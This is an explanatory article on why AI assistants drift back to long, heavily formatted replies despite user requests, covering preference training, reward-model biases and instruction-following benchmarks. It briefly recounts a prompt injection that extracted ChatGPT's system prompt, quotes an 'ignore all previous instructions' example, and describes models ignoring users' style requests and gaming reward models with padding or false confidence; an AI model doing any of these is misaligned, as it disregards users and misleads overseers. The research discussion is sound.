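# Why AI Assistants Return to Default Length and Formatting Despite Explicit Instructions

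## What it means to ignore a length or formatting request

Unless the user asks for something else, AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to write several paragraphs where one might do, and to use headings, bold phrases, and bulleted or numbered lists. When users ask for a different length or format, the assistant often complies. But sometimes it ignores the request from the start, and sometimes it complies for a few replies and then stops, although the user has not withdrawn the request.

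In an invented example, a user planning a trip to Lisbon starts by asking for short answers in plain prose with no lists. The assistant answers a question about where to stay in two sentences and one about tram tickets in three. Then the user asks what to do on a rainy day, and the assistant replies with about 300 words, including headings for museums, food and markets, bullets under each heading, and a closing offer to draw up an itinerary. Users of these products describe conversations much like this one.

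A model's *default* is the length and formatting it uses when nobody has asked for a particular style. A *style request* is an explicit instruction about length or formatting, such as "under 80 words" or "no bullet points". A *reversion* is a reply that follows the default when a style request asked for something else. A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply. The rainy-day reply is a reversion at the third turn. *Drift* is a fall in compliance over the turns of a conversation while the request still stands.

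A single lapse at the third turn is weak evidence of drift. A model that randomly broke the rule in a third of its replies, with no decline in compliance over time, would still produce two compliant replies followed by a lapse in about 15% of conversations. Showing drift requires comparing compliance at each turn across many conversations.

A style request also has to be explicit to count as ignored. In *Developing Effective Educational Chatbots with ChatGPT prompts* (2023), a case study on teaching social media literacy, the researchers wanted a conversational answer and told ChatGPT to behave as a friend, but it answered in bullet points. This was not a return to the default despite instructions, because the prompt had not mentioned formatting. The default also doesn't have to be long and bulleted. In *Custom Instructions Are Useless*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one poster complained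 that ChatGPT kept writing in clipped one-liners and went back to them within minutes of each correction.

When a request matches the assistant's default, a reply that satisfies it is little evidence that the assistant followed the request. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark built from instructions people gave in real chats, screens each instruction by generating replies to 100 tasks without it. It drops the instruction as trivial if the replies satisfy it anyway.

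### What the model reads before it replies

A language model handles text in *tokens*, short chunks that are often a whole common word and sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. It writes a reply one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it, called the *context*. The model has no other record of the conversation, so at every turn the software sends it the exchange so far, including its own earlier replies. In the Lisbon conversation, the request for short prose is still in the context at the third turn, word for word, along with two replies that followed it. Early text drops out only if the conversation outgrows the available space or the product trims it. The usual term, "forgetting", can therefore mislead. Claessens (2026), in the Clubic article *Pourquoi ChatGPT finit-il (trop) souvent par faire exactement ce que vous lui...*, asks why ChatGPT forgets instructions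 that are still visible in the conversation.

A developer who builds a product on a model can put standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which comes before the conversation and which the product's users usually never see. A user's messages can conflict with those instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presents the company's rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer forbids giving away the solution, the student tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, and the developer's message takes precedence. A system prompt can override a style request in the same way. If it calls for bulleted summaries, a user who asks for prose may get bullets and have no way to find out why.

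ChatGPT users can also save *custom instructions*, which are notes about themselves and how they would like it to respond. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes these as applying to new conversations, while a help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, says they take effect immediately in all chats, so it is unclear whether they affect a chat already under way. The instructions are added to the model's context as text. When the feature appeared in July 2023, a user known as swyx got ChatGPT to reveal how it worked. Willison, in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*, reproduced the result and found that OpenAI was adding the notes to the system prompt, with a remark that what users had written about themselves was "not relevant to 99% of requests". OpenAI may well have changed the remark since, but it shows that a saved preference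 can evidently reach the model alongside advice that the user never wrote.

Models usually write formatting as text in *Markdown*, a convention in which a hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading, a hyphen or asterisk makes a bullet, and a pair of asterisks on either side of a phrase makes it bold. The ChatGPT window converts these marks into layout, but a text message or a plain-text field on a website shows the marks themselves. For a developer whose product displays plain text, "no Markdown" is therefore a requirement rather than a preference. The *Model Spec* (2024), an early edition of OpenAI's rules, set Markdown and a chatty style as the default in interactive use and minimal formatting as the default otherwise, and allowed further instructions to override either.

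Formatting can also disappear after the model writes it. A poster in *Feature Request* found that ChatGPT's bullets and numbers vanished when pasted into another program. In *GPT-40 keeps responding in paragraph format*, a user complains of asking for a list and getting paragraphs, but the reply the user pasted opens with "Here's a list" and numbers its first entry. The model may have written a list that lost its line breaks in display or copying.

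### Three kinds of failure

In the simplest case, the assistant's first reply ignores the request. In *Excessive Bullet Point Formatting Issue in ChatGPT Responses*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Sam reported that ChatGPT put bullets into letters and messages, sometimes even after an explicit request for paragraphs. Another user in the thread had the same problem with an email in ChatGPT 5.2, a version from December 2025, but did not mention asking for a different layout. In *Chatgpt refuses to format responses correctly*, from about September 2024, the user had saved custom instructions never to use bold or numbered lists, and ChatGPT constantly used both. When the user repeated the rule about bold, ChatGPT apologised and used bold in the same reply. The apology shows that the reminder affected what the model wrote, even though it did not change the formatting.

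Sometimes the assistant follows a formatting request at first and then stops. A poster in *The Battle Against Numbered Lists*, also from about September 2024, had told ChatGPT "in five ways" in custom instructions to write continuously and make no lists. ChatGPT ignored this after three messages, and repeating the request in the conversation worked for only another message or two. In *GPT-4o Markdown Output Issue*, from around October 2024, a developer had banned Markdown in a system prompt, but after a first reply that was mostly free of it, later replies were full of it. The prompt was muddled, though. It allowed "bullet points in plain text" and itself used the kind of formatting it prohibited, which another forum member advised removing. The same member warned that the latest GPT-4o models would not follow instructions for long as the conversation history grew.

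Users make the same complaint about products that store instructions for repeated use. *Custom GPTs not following instructions + no way to report it* describes a customised version of ChatGPT, used for editorial and genealogical work, that dropped its formatting rules during long sessions. In *Gemini Gem 2.5 losing instructions over long sessions*, Austin_Rhymer described a similar problem with Google's equivalent and suspected that the software had stopped passing the instructions to the model after a few queries. It looks the same to the user whether the model disregards an instruction or never receives it, and forum posts seldom contain enough information to tell which happened.

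A reply can follow the wording of a request and still miss its purpose. In *Developing Effective Educational Chatbots with ChatGPT prompts*, after the "friend" prompt had failed, the researchers asked for an explanation without bullet points, made interactive by asking questions. ChatGPT left out the bullets and set out its points in order instead. A program that searched the reply for bullet marks would have passed it, but the researchers wanted conversation, and an ordered series of points is still a list. Similarly, a 78-word reply that is half preamble meets an 80-word limit but isn't brief in the sense the user meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that when instructions conflict, the model should give priority to "the letter and spirit" of those with higher authority, though the spirit is much harder to check than the letter.

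### How common the complaint is

These forum posts are anecdotes. They show that the complaint has persisted through several versions of the product, but not how often it arises, since people whose requests work have little reason to post. The complaint is still current. *The Biggest Limitations Of ChatGPT* (Parvez, 2026), published by Engadget on 24 November, includes losing track of instructions in long conversations. Four days later, Claessens wrote that ChatGPT ends up forgetting requests to be brief and to avoid bullet points.

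Nobody appears to have published a count of ignored length and formatting requests in real chat logs. The closest evidence is in *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Human annotators read 50 conversations, containing more than 500 utterances, and gave reasons for the signs of dissatisfaction they found. "Style" made up 6.99% of the reasons. The published percentages all fit a total of 415 labels, which would mean 29 were for style.

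That figure could overstate or understate how often assistants ignore length and formatting requests. It could be too high because the category covers formal or casual tone as well as length and the choice between bullets and paragraphs, and because it includes users who stated no preference until they saw the reply. It could be too low because 50.36% of the labels were "revision", where the user asks for the answer again or for changes to it, and some of those users may well have wanted a shorter or plainer version. Logs also leave out users who give up without saying so. *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study, found that abandonment was especially common among inexperienced users, who did not know they could give feedback. One participant who persisted described spending hours restating the context or else starting a new chat.

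Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks, and 170 of them described their greatest frustration with AI chat models. Thirteen answers (7.6%) concerned failures to follow instructions, such as ignored format directives. Another thirteen concerned verbosity, including excessive preambles and lists, and seventeen (10%) concerned lost context, such as forgotten instructions. Invented facts and citations were a much more common complaint, with 38 answers. Awan and colleagues sorted the answers themselves, without an independent check, and treat the counts as a rough guide to users' concerns, not as estimates of prevalence.

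### Why so small a failure matters

Ignoring a length or formatting request can waste the user's time. Sam complained of having to ask for reformulations or remove the bullets by hand, and a long reply takes longer to read whether or not it contains more. Longer replies may also be worse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) grouped replies by their length relative to others from the same model on the same instruction, and found that performance on its six tasks was mostly higher where replies were shorter. This is a correlation, and a conversation that is already going wrong may produce longer replies, so the finding doesn't show that shortening a reply would improve the answer.

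Formatting failures are also unusually easy to see. A user can notice a bullet point without any expertise, but has to look up a doubtful date. *Chatgpt refuses to format responses correctly* argues that if ChatGPT ignores instructions about formatting, it must be ignoring subtler ones too. That does not necessarily follow, because training might shape layout far more rigidly than it shapes, say, the choice of which facts to include. A model could then be bad at following formatting instructions and good at following others. But the user still has less reason to trust that the model followed the other instructions, and no equally quick way to check.

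Lack of ability is a poor explanation for the Lisbon reply, because a model that has just written two short answers in plain prose can write a third. The request also involves no danger that would justify a refusal. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should honour user requests unless these conflict with instructions from the developer or OpenAI. In the October revision, OpenAI acknowledges that its defaults will not suit all users and contexts, and allows users and developers to override many of them. So if the request reached the model and no higher instruction conflicted with it, the most likely explanation is that a habit acquired in training visibly overrode the user's stated wish. The habit probably comes mainly from preference training, in which developers train a model towards replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher.

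## Where the default length and formatting come from

Developers build an assistant from a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text from a large collection of documents. They then train it on example questions with good answers, and it picks up whatever headings or lists those answers contain. Preference training usually follows. Several studies have found that replies come out longer and more heavily formatted after this stage. The way this training works explains how a slight preference among readers can become the default in almost all of the model's replies.

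### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training starts with a person, or sometimes another language model, reading two replies to the same prompt and picking the better one. The record includes the choice but not the reason for it, so if the chosen reply was both more accurate and longer, one can't tell from the data which quality decided it.

From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives a score *R*(*x*, *y*) to a reply *y* to a prompt *x*. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability that one reply beats the other:

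$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. If people pick the longer of two replies slightly more often than not, the reward model can predict their choices better by scoring longer replies slightly higher.

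The assistant then writes replies of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is the procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A penalty holds the assistant close to the model it started as, which discourages repetitive text that happens to score well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the result that this training would reach if it worked perfectly:

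$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the starting model writes a given reply, π* is the probability after training, and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers usually set β well below one, so dividing by it magnifies differences in score.

Suppose readers prefer the longer of two otherwise equal replies 55.7% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer reply then scores about 0.23 points higher. Suppose also that the starting model writes each version equally often, and that β is 0.04, the value *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used in its main experiments. After perfect training, the longer reply would be about 300 times as likely as the shorter one, so the model would write the shorter one less than 1% of the time, even though readers chose it 44% of the time. Real training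 stops short of this ideal, and scores depend on much besides length, but the calculation shows why a model's habits can be far more uniform than the preferences behind them.

### Early evidence on length

Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, a set of human judgements on long answers to open questions. The longer answer won 59.6% of comparisons in a set of answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% in a set of computer-generated conversations. They then used each set to train small Llama models with RLHF. The average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on the technical questions and from 59 to 94 on the conversations.

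To check whether the longer replies were simply better, the researchers sorted replies into bands of similar length and compared scores within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2% of the improvement in score remained, so nearly all of it came from writing more. For the conversations, 27% remained, and for the technical questions, 53% did. Replies to the technical questions had started close to the length limit and had less room to grow.

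They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored replies only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. Language models judged these comparisons and may themselves favour longer replies. That bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model produced even longer text but won only 48% of comparisons. Training towards a target length apparently changed the content of the replies as well as their length.

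The mild preference for longer replies more than doubled their length, largely because the reward model exaggerated it. In sets of eight replies to the same WebGPT prompt, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, although it predicted human choices correctly only 61.5% of the time. It scored the two replies in most training pairs almost equally, and when it scored them very differently, it mostly favored the longer one, because length is easier to detect than accuracy. Removing the length imbalance from the data did not always help. In the conversation set, it lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

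### Formatting and the leaderboards

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. In AlpacaEval benchmark data, where GPT-4 was the judge, the gap was wider, at 325 words against 239. Both people and GPT-4 also tended to choose answers with bold type, lists and exclamation marks, and this tendency was stronger in GPT-4.

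These averages do not isolate the effect of formatting, because a better model may also format more. So the researchers made pairs of answers that differed in a single feature, 200 for each feature. An unbiased judge would have chosen each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time.

Very little data can put such a bias into a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one on comparisons from which they had removed every reply containing a list, and it scored the list version of an answer higher 51% of the time. When they added comparisons in which the list version always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%. For bold type, the same proportion raised it from 57.5% to 88%. They then used these reward models to train a Llama model that already tended to use bold and lists, and it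 used both more often, even with the reward model built from the filtered data. Methods that generated and scored new replies throughout training increased this tendency most, since a model can add bold type to an answer much more easily than it can improve the answer.

Leaderboards gave developers a further reason to tolerate long, formatted answers. AlpacaEval ranked models by how often GPT-4 preferred their replies to a reference model's, so a model could climb by writing more. A length-controlled version appeared in 2024. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), it fits a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes length, then removes the length term to estimate how often a model would win if the two replies were equally long. The adjusted rankings were harder to manipulate and agreed better with those of Chatbot Arena, which introduced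 its own correction for length and Markdown in the same year. These corrections change how a leaderboard counts votes but not the votes themselves, so a reward model trained on the raw votes can still pick up the bias.

### Whether reward models still favour length

Researchers were still finding these biases in 2026, when *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* listed length, paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks among the features to correct for. But the bias is no longer always in the same direction.

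*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer and two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often for both versions, but none of the five did. An older model ranked the concise correct answer above the wrong one no more often than chance, but usually ranked the padded one above it. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

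The results differ for chat questions. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on Chatbot Arena votes in which people chose the answer with less superficial appeal, such as the shorter one. The models agreed with the voters between 20% and 51% of the time, and 33% on average, where chance would give 50%. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so these figures do not mean that reward models usually contradict people, but they do show that style still outweighs other qualities when the two conflict. The results for maths and chat may well be compatible, since padding is plainly useless in a worked sum but can pass for thoroughness in an open-ended answer.

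Liu and colleagues also trained two small assistants on one of these reward models, from 2024. The first assistant's average reply grew from 274 to 331 words, and the second's from 301 to 318. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated the first assistant's replies as clearly more padded after training but almost no better, with a score of 4.29 out of 10, up from 4.24. When trained on a corrected version of the reward model, the same assistant averaged 285 words and scored 4.53.

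Developers have reason to be careful about penalising length directly, because it can cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for every token while training a small Llama model. Its replies became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Confidence and accuracy did not change when they trained without the penalty. They attribute this to reward models giving higher scores for several superficial features at once, so a model that can no longer raise its score by writing more raises it by sounding more confident.

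### How much assistants write when little is needed

In January 2026 Borisov and colleagues published YapBench, a benchmark of default length. It consists of 304 English prompts for which a very short answer is enough, each paired with the shortest reply that the researchers considered correct, clear and sufficient. For "Who wrote 1984?" that is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters including the space. The score for a prompt is the number of extra characters in the model's reply:

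$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{length of reply} - \text{length of shortest sufficient answer})$$

The prompts fall into three categories. Sixty are empty or unclear inputs, such as a row of dots or the single word "help", where a brief request for clarification would do. Another 126 ask for a single fact. The remaining 118 ask for one line of code or a single command. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in each category. The table shows some of the 76 models tested.

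| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 540 |

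*Median characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer, from Borisov and colleagues.*

A model can be terse in one category and wordy in another. GPT-5 typically added 8.5 characters to a simple fact but wrote about 270 extra characters when the input made no sense. GPT-4o answered such input with a fairly brief request for clarification but surrounded a one-line command with nearly 400 characters of explanation. In one of the benchmark's examples, someone sends only the number 42, and Gemini 3 Flash replies with sections on science, sport, literature and computing.

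GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, had the best overall score. Among the 57 models with a known release date, later ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, weak enough to be chance. Some developers cut length sharply between versions. The Chinese model GLM went from 1,427 extra characters in version 4.5, the worst score of all, to 66 in version 4.7. The results don't include any models released in 2026.

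YapBench is strict enough to count even a plain full sentence naming Orwell as excess. It also ignores Markdown characters, so it measures extra text rather than formatting itself. The researchers sent the prompts straight to the models with no system prompt, whereas a consumer app may add instructions that change the length. Most importantly, YapBench measures default length and doesn't test whether a model obeys a request to be brief, so a model with a poor score might still answer in one word when told to.

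### What a small ban does to an answer

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that a model often could not change the length and formatting of an answer without damaging its content. They took 40 questions that call for a substantial answer, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for a job interview, and added a small ban to each. Some bans covered punctuation, such as commas or colons, and others covered the word "the" or connecting words such as "however". One instruction prohibited bullets, numbered lists and dashes and required flowing prose, which is close to what many users request.

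The models mostly followed the bans, but their answers became much less complete. Judges compared each answer with one the same model had written without the ban. Across seven models, from small open ones to GPT-4o-mini, comprehensiveness ratings fell by 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge. Banning commas cut Llama-3.1-8B's average answer from 685 tokens to 297. Even banning openers such as "Certainly!" cut Qwen-2.5-7B's average answer from 448 words to 113.

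The ban on lists was among the mildest restrictions. According to GPT-4o-mini as judge, it made answers from Llama and Qwen 12–13% less comprehensive, while those from Mistral, a third model, improved by 5%. In a separate check on eight of the questions, answers without lists kept 89% of the original length but only 58% of the original factual claims. It is hard to say how much of that loss the ban caused, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ in some of their claims, by an unknown amount.

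Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that the models had learned content and form together. Asked about gradient descent, a method for training neural networks, Llama might open with a bold title and continue with a structured explanation, but when commas or the word "the" were banned, it began in plain prose and wrote a short summary. The models could still give a fuller answer under these bans. When the researchers let a model answer freely and then rewrite the result to comply, Llama and Mistral kept more than 90% of the original length. Base models showed only small and inconsistent effects under the same bans. This suggests that the dependence of content on form comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, although the comparison does not separate preference training from the example answers that precede it. Base models also wrote worse answers to begin with,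 which left less room for a decline.

The researchers also tested whether they could predict the length of an answer before the model had written any of it. A simple statistical predictor, using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, explained 51–94% of the variation in answer length. They take this as evidence that the model settles on a short answer in advance. The result is less striking than it looks, because the test mixed prompts with and without bans, and the bans shortened answers so much that a predictor could do well just by detecting whether a ban was present.

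The estimated harm from the bans depended heavily on how the answers were evaluated. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answers one at a time, the bans appeared to lower quality by an average of 3.5%. When it compared restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, the loss in comprehensiveness was 23.4%. For the ban on lists, the figures were zero and 12.9%. The researchers conclude that a judge shown only a short, accurate answer will miss what was left out. That is plausible, but the judge's instructions also differed. The researchers told it to ignore formatting when scoring single answers, but for pairs they asked how comprehensive each answer was and included "structured explanation" in the definition. An answer could therefore lose points for leaving out lists that the user had banned, so some of the gap between 3.5% and 23.4% probably comes from the scoring rules.

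Human ratings support the main finding. Ten people with scientific or technical training compared 960 pairs of answers without knowing which answer was written under a ban. They rated the restricted answers 17–47% less comprehensive, depending on the model, and the drop in information was 1.5 to 2.3 times the drop in readability and concision. The models were mostly small and all older than today's leading assistants, which may handle such bans better. The study also measures how answers suffer when models obey, and does not show that models break style requests to protect the content. But it makes their return to the default easier to understand. If a model has learned to give its fullest answers in one form, switching to another means giving up some of what training rewarded.

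### The case for the default

Many people like structure and detail. Chatbot Arena's voters chose longer, more formatted answers on average, and the human readers in the study of small bans found the unrestricted answers more helpful and easier to read. Length can also be a fair sign of quality. Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative, and Borisov and colleagues cite work suggesting that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information. Someone who asks how to start a small business probably wants steps, and may not know enough to ask for them. A developer has to choose some default when users express no preference, and a fairly full, structured answer is reasonable for a question like that.

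A long answer is a poor default for a question with a one-word answer. A large minority also prefers shorter answers, and even in the WebGPT comparisons, people picked the shorter one 44% of the time. The people who make these choices may not resemble the eventual users. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often rely on a small group of paid labellers to represent all users.

A style request removes most of this uncertainty because the user has said what they want. The average reader's preference is then no longer a good reason for a long answer. In preference training, the reward model scores a reply together with its prompt, so it could learn to favour detail in general and brevity when the user asks for it. Whether it does depends on how often the training comparisons include such requests and whether the people judging them treated breaking a requested limit as a serious fault.

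Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points when a reply stays within an 80-word limit, and 0.8 points for the extra detail in a 300-word reply. The long reply scores higher, so training makes the model more likely to break the limit. Developers can make the limit count for more, for instance by also training on constraints that a program can check. Otherwise, the training that produced the default can also teach the model to follow it despite the user's instructions.

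## How benchmarks measure compliance in a single reply

Most benchmarks of instruction following began with requirements that a short program can check, such as staying under 80 words, because two readers may disagree about whether a reply is "conversational". Each requirement is called a *constraint*, so "under 80 words, no bullets, no headings" contains three. The *compliance rate* is the share of replies that satisfy a given constraint. The *task-level pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the reply satisfies every constraint.

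### IFEval's constraints

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Each of its 541 prompts combines a simple task, such as writing a blog post, with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types. The researchers used a language model to help remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then edited the results by hand.

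Four of the 25 types concern length. Three set a number of words, sentences or paragraphs, and the fourth sets both the number of paragraphs and the first word of one of them. Six types concern format, such as an exact number of bullet points, a title in double angle brackets, a minimum number of highlighted passages, or a reply entirely in the JSON data format. The other 15 cover things like keywords, capital letters, commas and the language of the reply.

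None of IFEval's instruction types bans bullets, headings or bold. Its format constraints mostly require the model to add formatting, whereas users who complain on forums usually want it left out. A model could therefore score 100% on IFEval and still put bullets in an email when the user asked for paragraphs.

IFEval scores each reply in two ways. *Strict* scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it, so a reply can fail for a trivial reason. For example, if an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a program searching for the exact text may miss it because of the asterisks. *Loose* scoring also checks seven altered copies of the reply, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of the three. It counts the constraint as met if any version satisfies it.

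Loose scoring removes a reply's first and last lines because they often contain phrases such as "Sure, here it is" and "Hope it helps". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that removing a line can make a reply appear to meet a word limit it broke. Strict scoring is the better measure for a user who wants brevity, since that user wants to avoid such phrases too.

### Scoring one reply

Suppose the user in Lisbon asks what to do on a rainy day in "under 80 words, no bullets, no headings". Here is an invented reply, with its Markdown marks visible:

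```
Sure! Here are some great ways to enjoy Lisbon on a rainy day:
**Sights:** The Oceanarium will easily fill a morning, and the metro
stops a short walk away.
**Food:** Time Out Market has dozens of stalls under one roof, so you
can stay until the rain stops.
**Music:** Many restaurants in Alfama have live fado in the evening,
but book ahead because the small ones fill up quickly.
Would you like me to turn this into a plan for the whole day?
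```

The reply has 83 words, so it fails the length constraint under strict scoring. It passes the ban on bullets because no line starts with a hyphen, a number or a single asterisk, and the ban on headings because no line starts with a hash sign. It satisfies two of the three constraints but fails the task as a whole. Under loose scoring, removing the opening line cuts the count to 70 words, so the reply passes all three constraints.

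Most users would judge this reply more harshly. Its bold labels serve as headings, the three labelled lines form a list, and it opens and closes with filler. Except for its punctuation, the reply has returned to the default format, yet it earns two-thirds of the marks under strict scoring and full marks under loose scoring.

Small choices in the scoring program also affect the result. A cruder check that counted any line starting with an asterisk as a bullet would find three bullets in the reply, because each label starts with two asterisks. If the user had also banned bold, loose scoring would pass the reply on that instruction too, because it deletes asterisks before checking. Pass-or-fail scoring treats an 83-word reply the same as a 300-word one, so LIFEBench, a benchmark devoted to length, measures how far a reply misses its target.

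### What an IFEval score means

Zhou and colleagues reported *instruction-level* accuracy, which is the share of all constraints satisfied, and *prompt-level* accuracy, which is the task-level pass rate. Prompt-level accuracy is lower because one failure spoils the whole task. If a model had an independent 90% chance of satisfying each constraint, it would satisfy three at once only 73% of the time. Combining the two levels with strict and loose scoring gives four scores per model:

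| Model (2023) | Prompt-level, strict | Instruction-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

*IFEval's original results, from Zhou and colleagues.*

Later papers do not all report the same score. *VerIF* (2025), a study of training methods, uses the strict prompt-level score, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four. GPT-4's result could therefore appear as 77%, 81% or 85%, and a gap of a few points between papers may reflect only which score each paper reports.

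IFEval no longer separates the leading models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for GPT-5. Even some models with two billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, now exceed 80%. Models may have become better at following instructions in general, or developers may have trained them on the 25 types of instruction IFEval tests.

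### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

Training on IFEval's constraints is easy, because the templates are public and a program can mark the results. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, note that the technical report for one model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes creating training examples this way. To test whether such training carries over to other requests, they built IFBench, with 58 constraints that IFEval lacks. They collected some from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They added the constraints to user requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. The benchmark has 300 prompts.

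Models scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty. The researchers chose hard constraints for IFBench, such as using only words whose lengths are prime numbers or including ten palindromes. Even a model that had never trained on IFEval would probably do worse on these than on a word limit. One of their training experiments gives cleaner evidence of overfitting, because it kept the type of constraint the same and changed only the numbers. For example, they trained models on sentence limits between 20 and 40 and tested them on limits between 1 and 20. These models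 consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range as the test.

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, now runs IFBench on new models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it asks each model 294 questions, five times each, and averages the results. The table gives the most recent scores available for the main model families.

| Model | IFBench score | Date reported |
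|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (medium effort) | 83.3% | November 2026 |
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% | November 2026 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9% | November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.5% | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3–58.6% | May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 | no published score found | – |

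The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, and the May figures come from Ai2 (2026), the institute where several of IFBench's creators work. The score for Claude Fable 5 comes from Dataconomy's *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* (2026), which credits the data to Artificial Analysis. That configuration could fall back on an older model, Opus 4.8. The November leaderboard's summary lists only the top three models, so Artificial Analysis may have tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 and left them out of the summary. If it did, none scored above 82.9%.

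In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its overall index of model intelligence because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. A month earlier, Ai2 had presented IFBench as a rare test that had not saturated. The top scores had bunched together in the low eighties, but Claude models, which ranked near the top of the Artificial Analysis index, were still about 20 points behind. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that models rarely get better at following complex instructions as a by-product of training in coding and tool use, which is where developers concentrate.

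Claude's low scores do not show that it is worse at following ordinary style requests. Only one of the 58 constraints sets a range for total word count. Another requires a list with a separator other than bullets, so the reply is still a list. One internally named "no_bullets_bullets" requires at least two bullet points. None bans headings or bold.

Many IFBench failures also occur because the model lacks the skill to follow the instruction, not because it returns to its defaults, and a pass rate doesn't separate the two. Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025), in *When Models Can’t Follow*, gave 256 models the same 20 tests in October 2025, and the overall pass rate was 43.7%. Models passed only 12% of the tests that involved manipulating strings of letters, but 66.9% of those that set constraints such as avoiding a common letter. The overall figure depends mostly on how many tests of each kind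 the researchers included, and it is a poor estimate of how often an assistant ignores a request for plain paragraphs.

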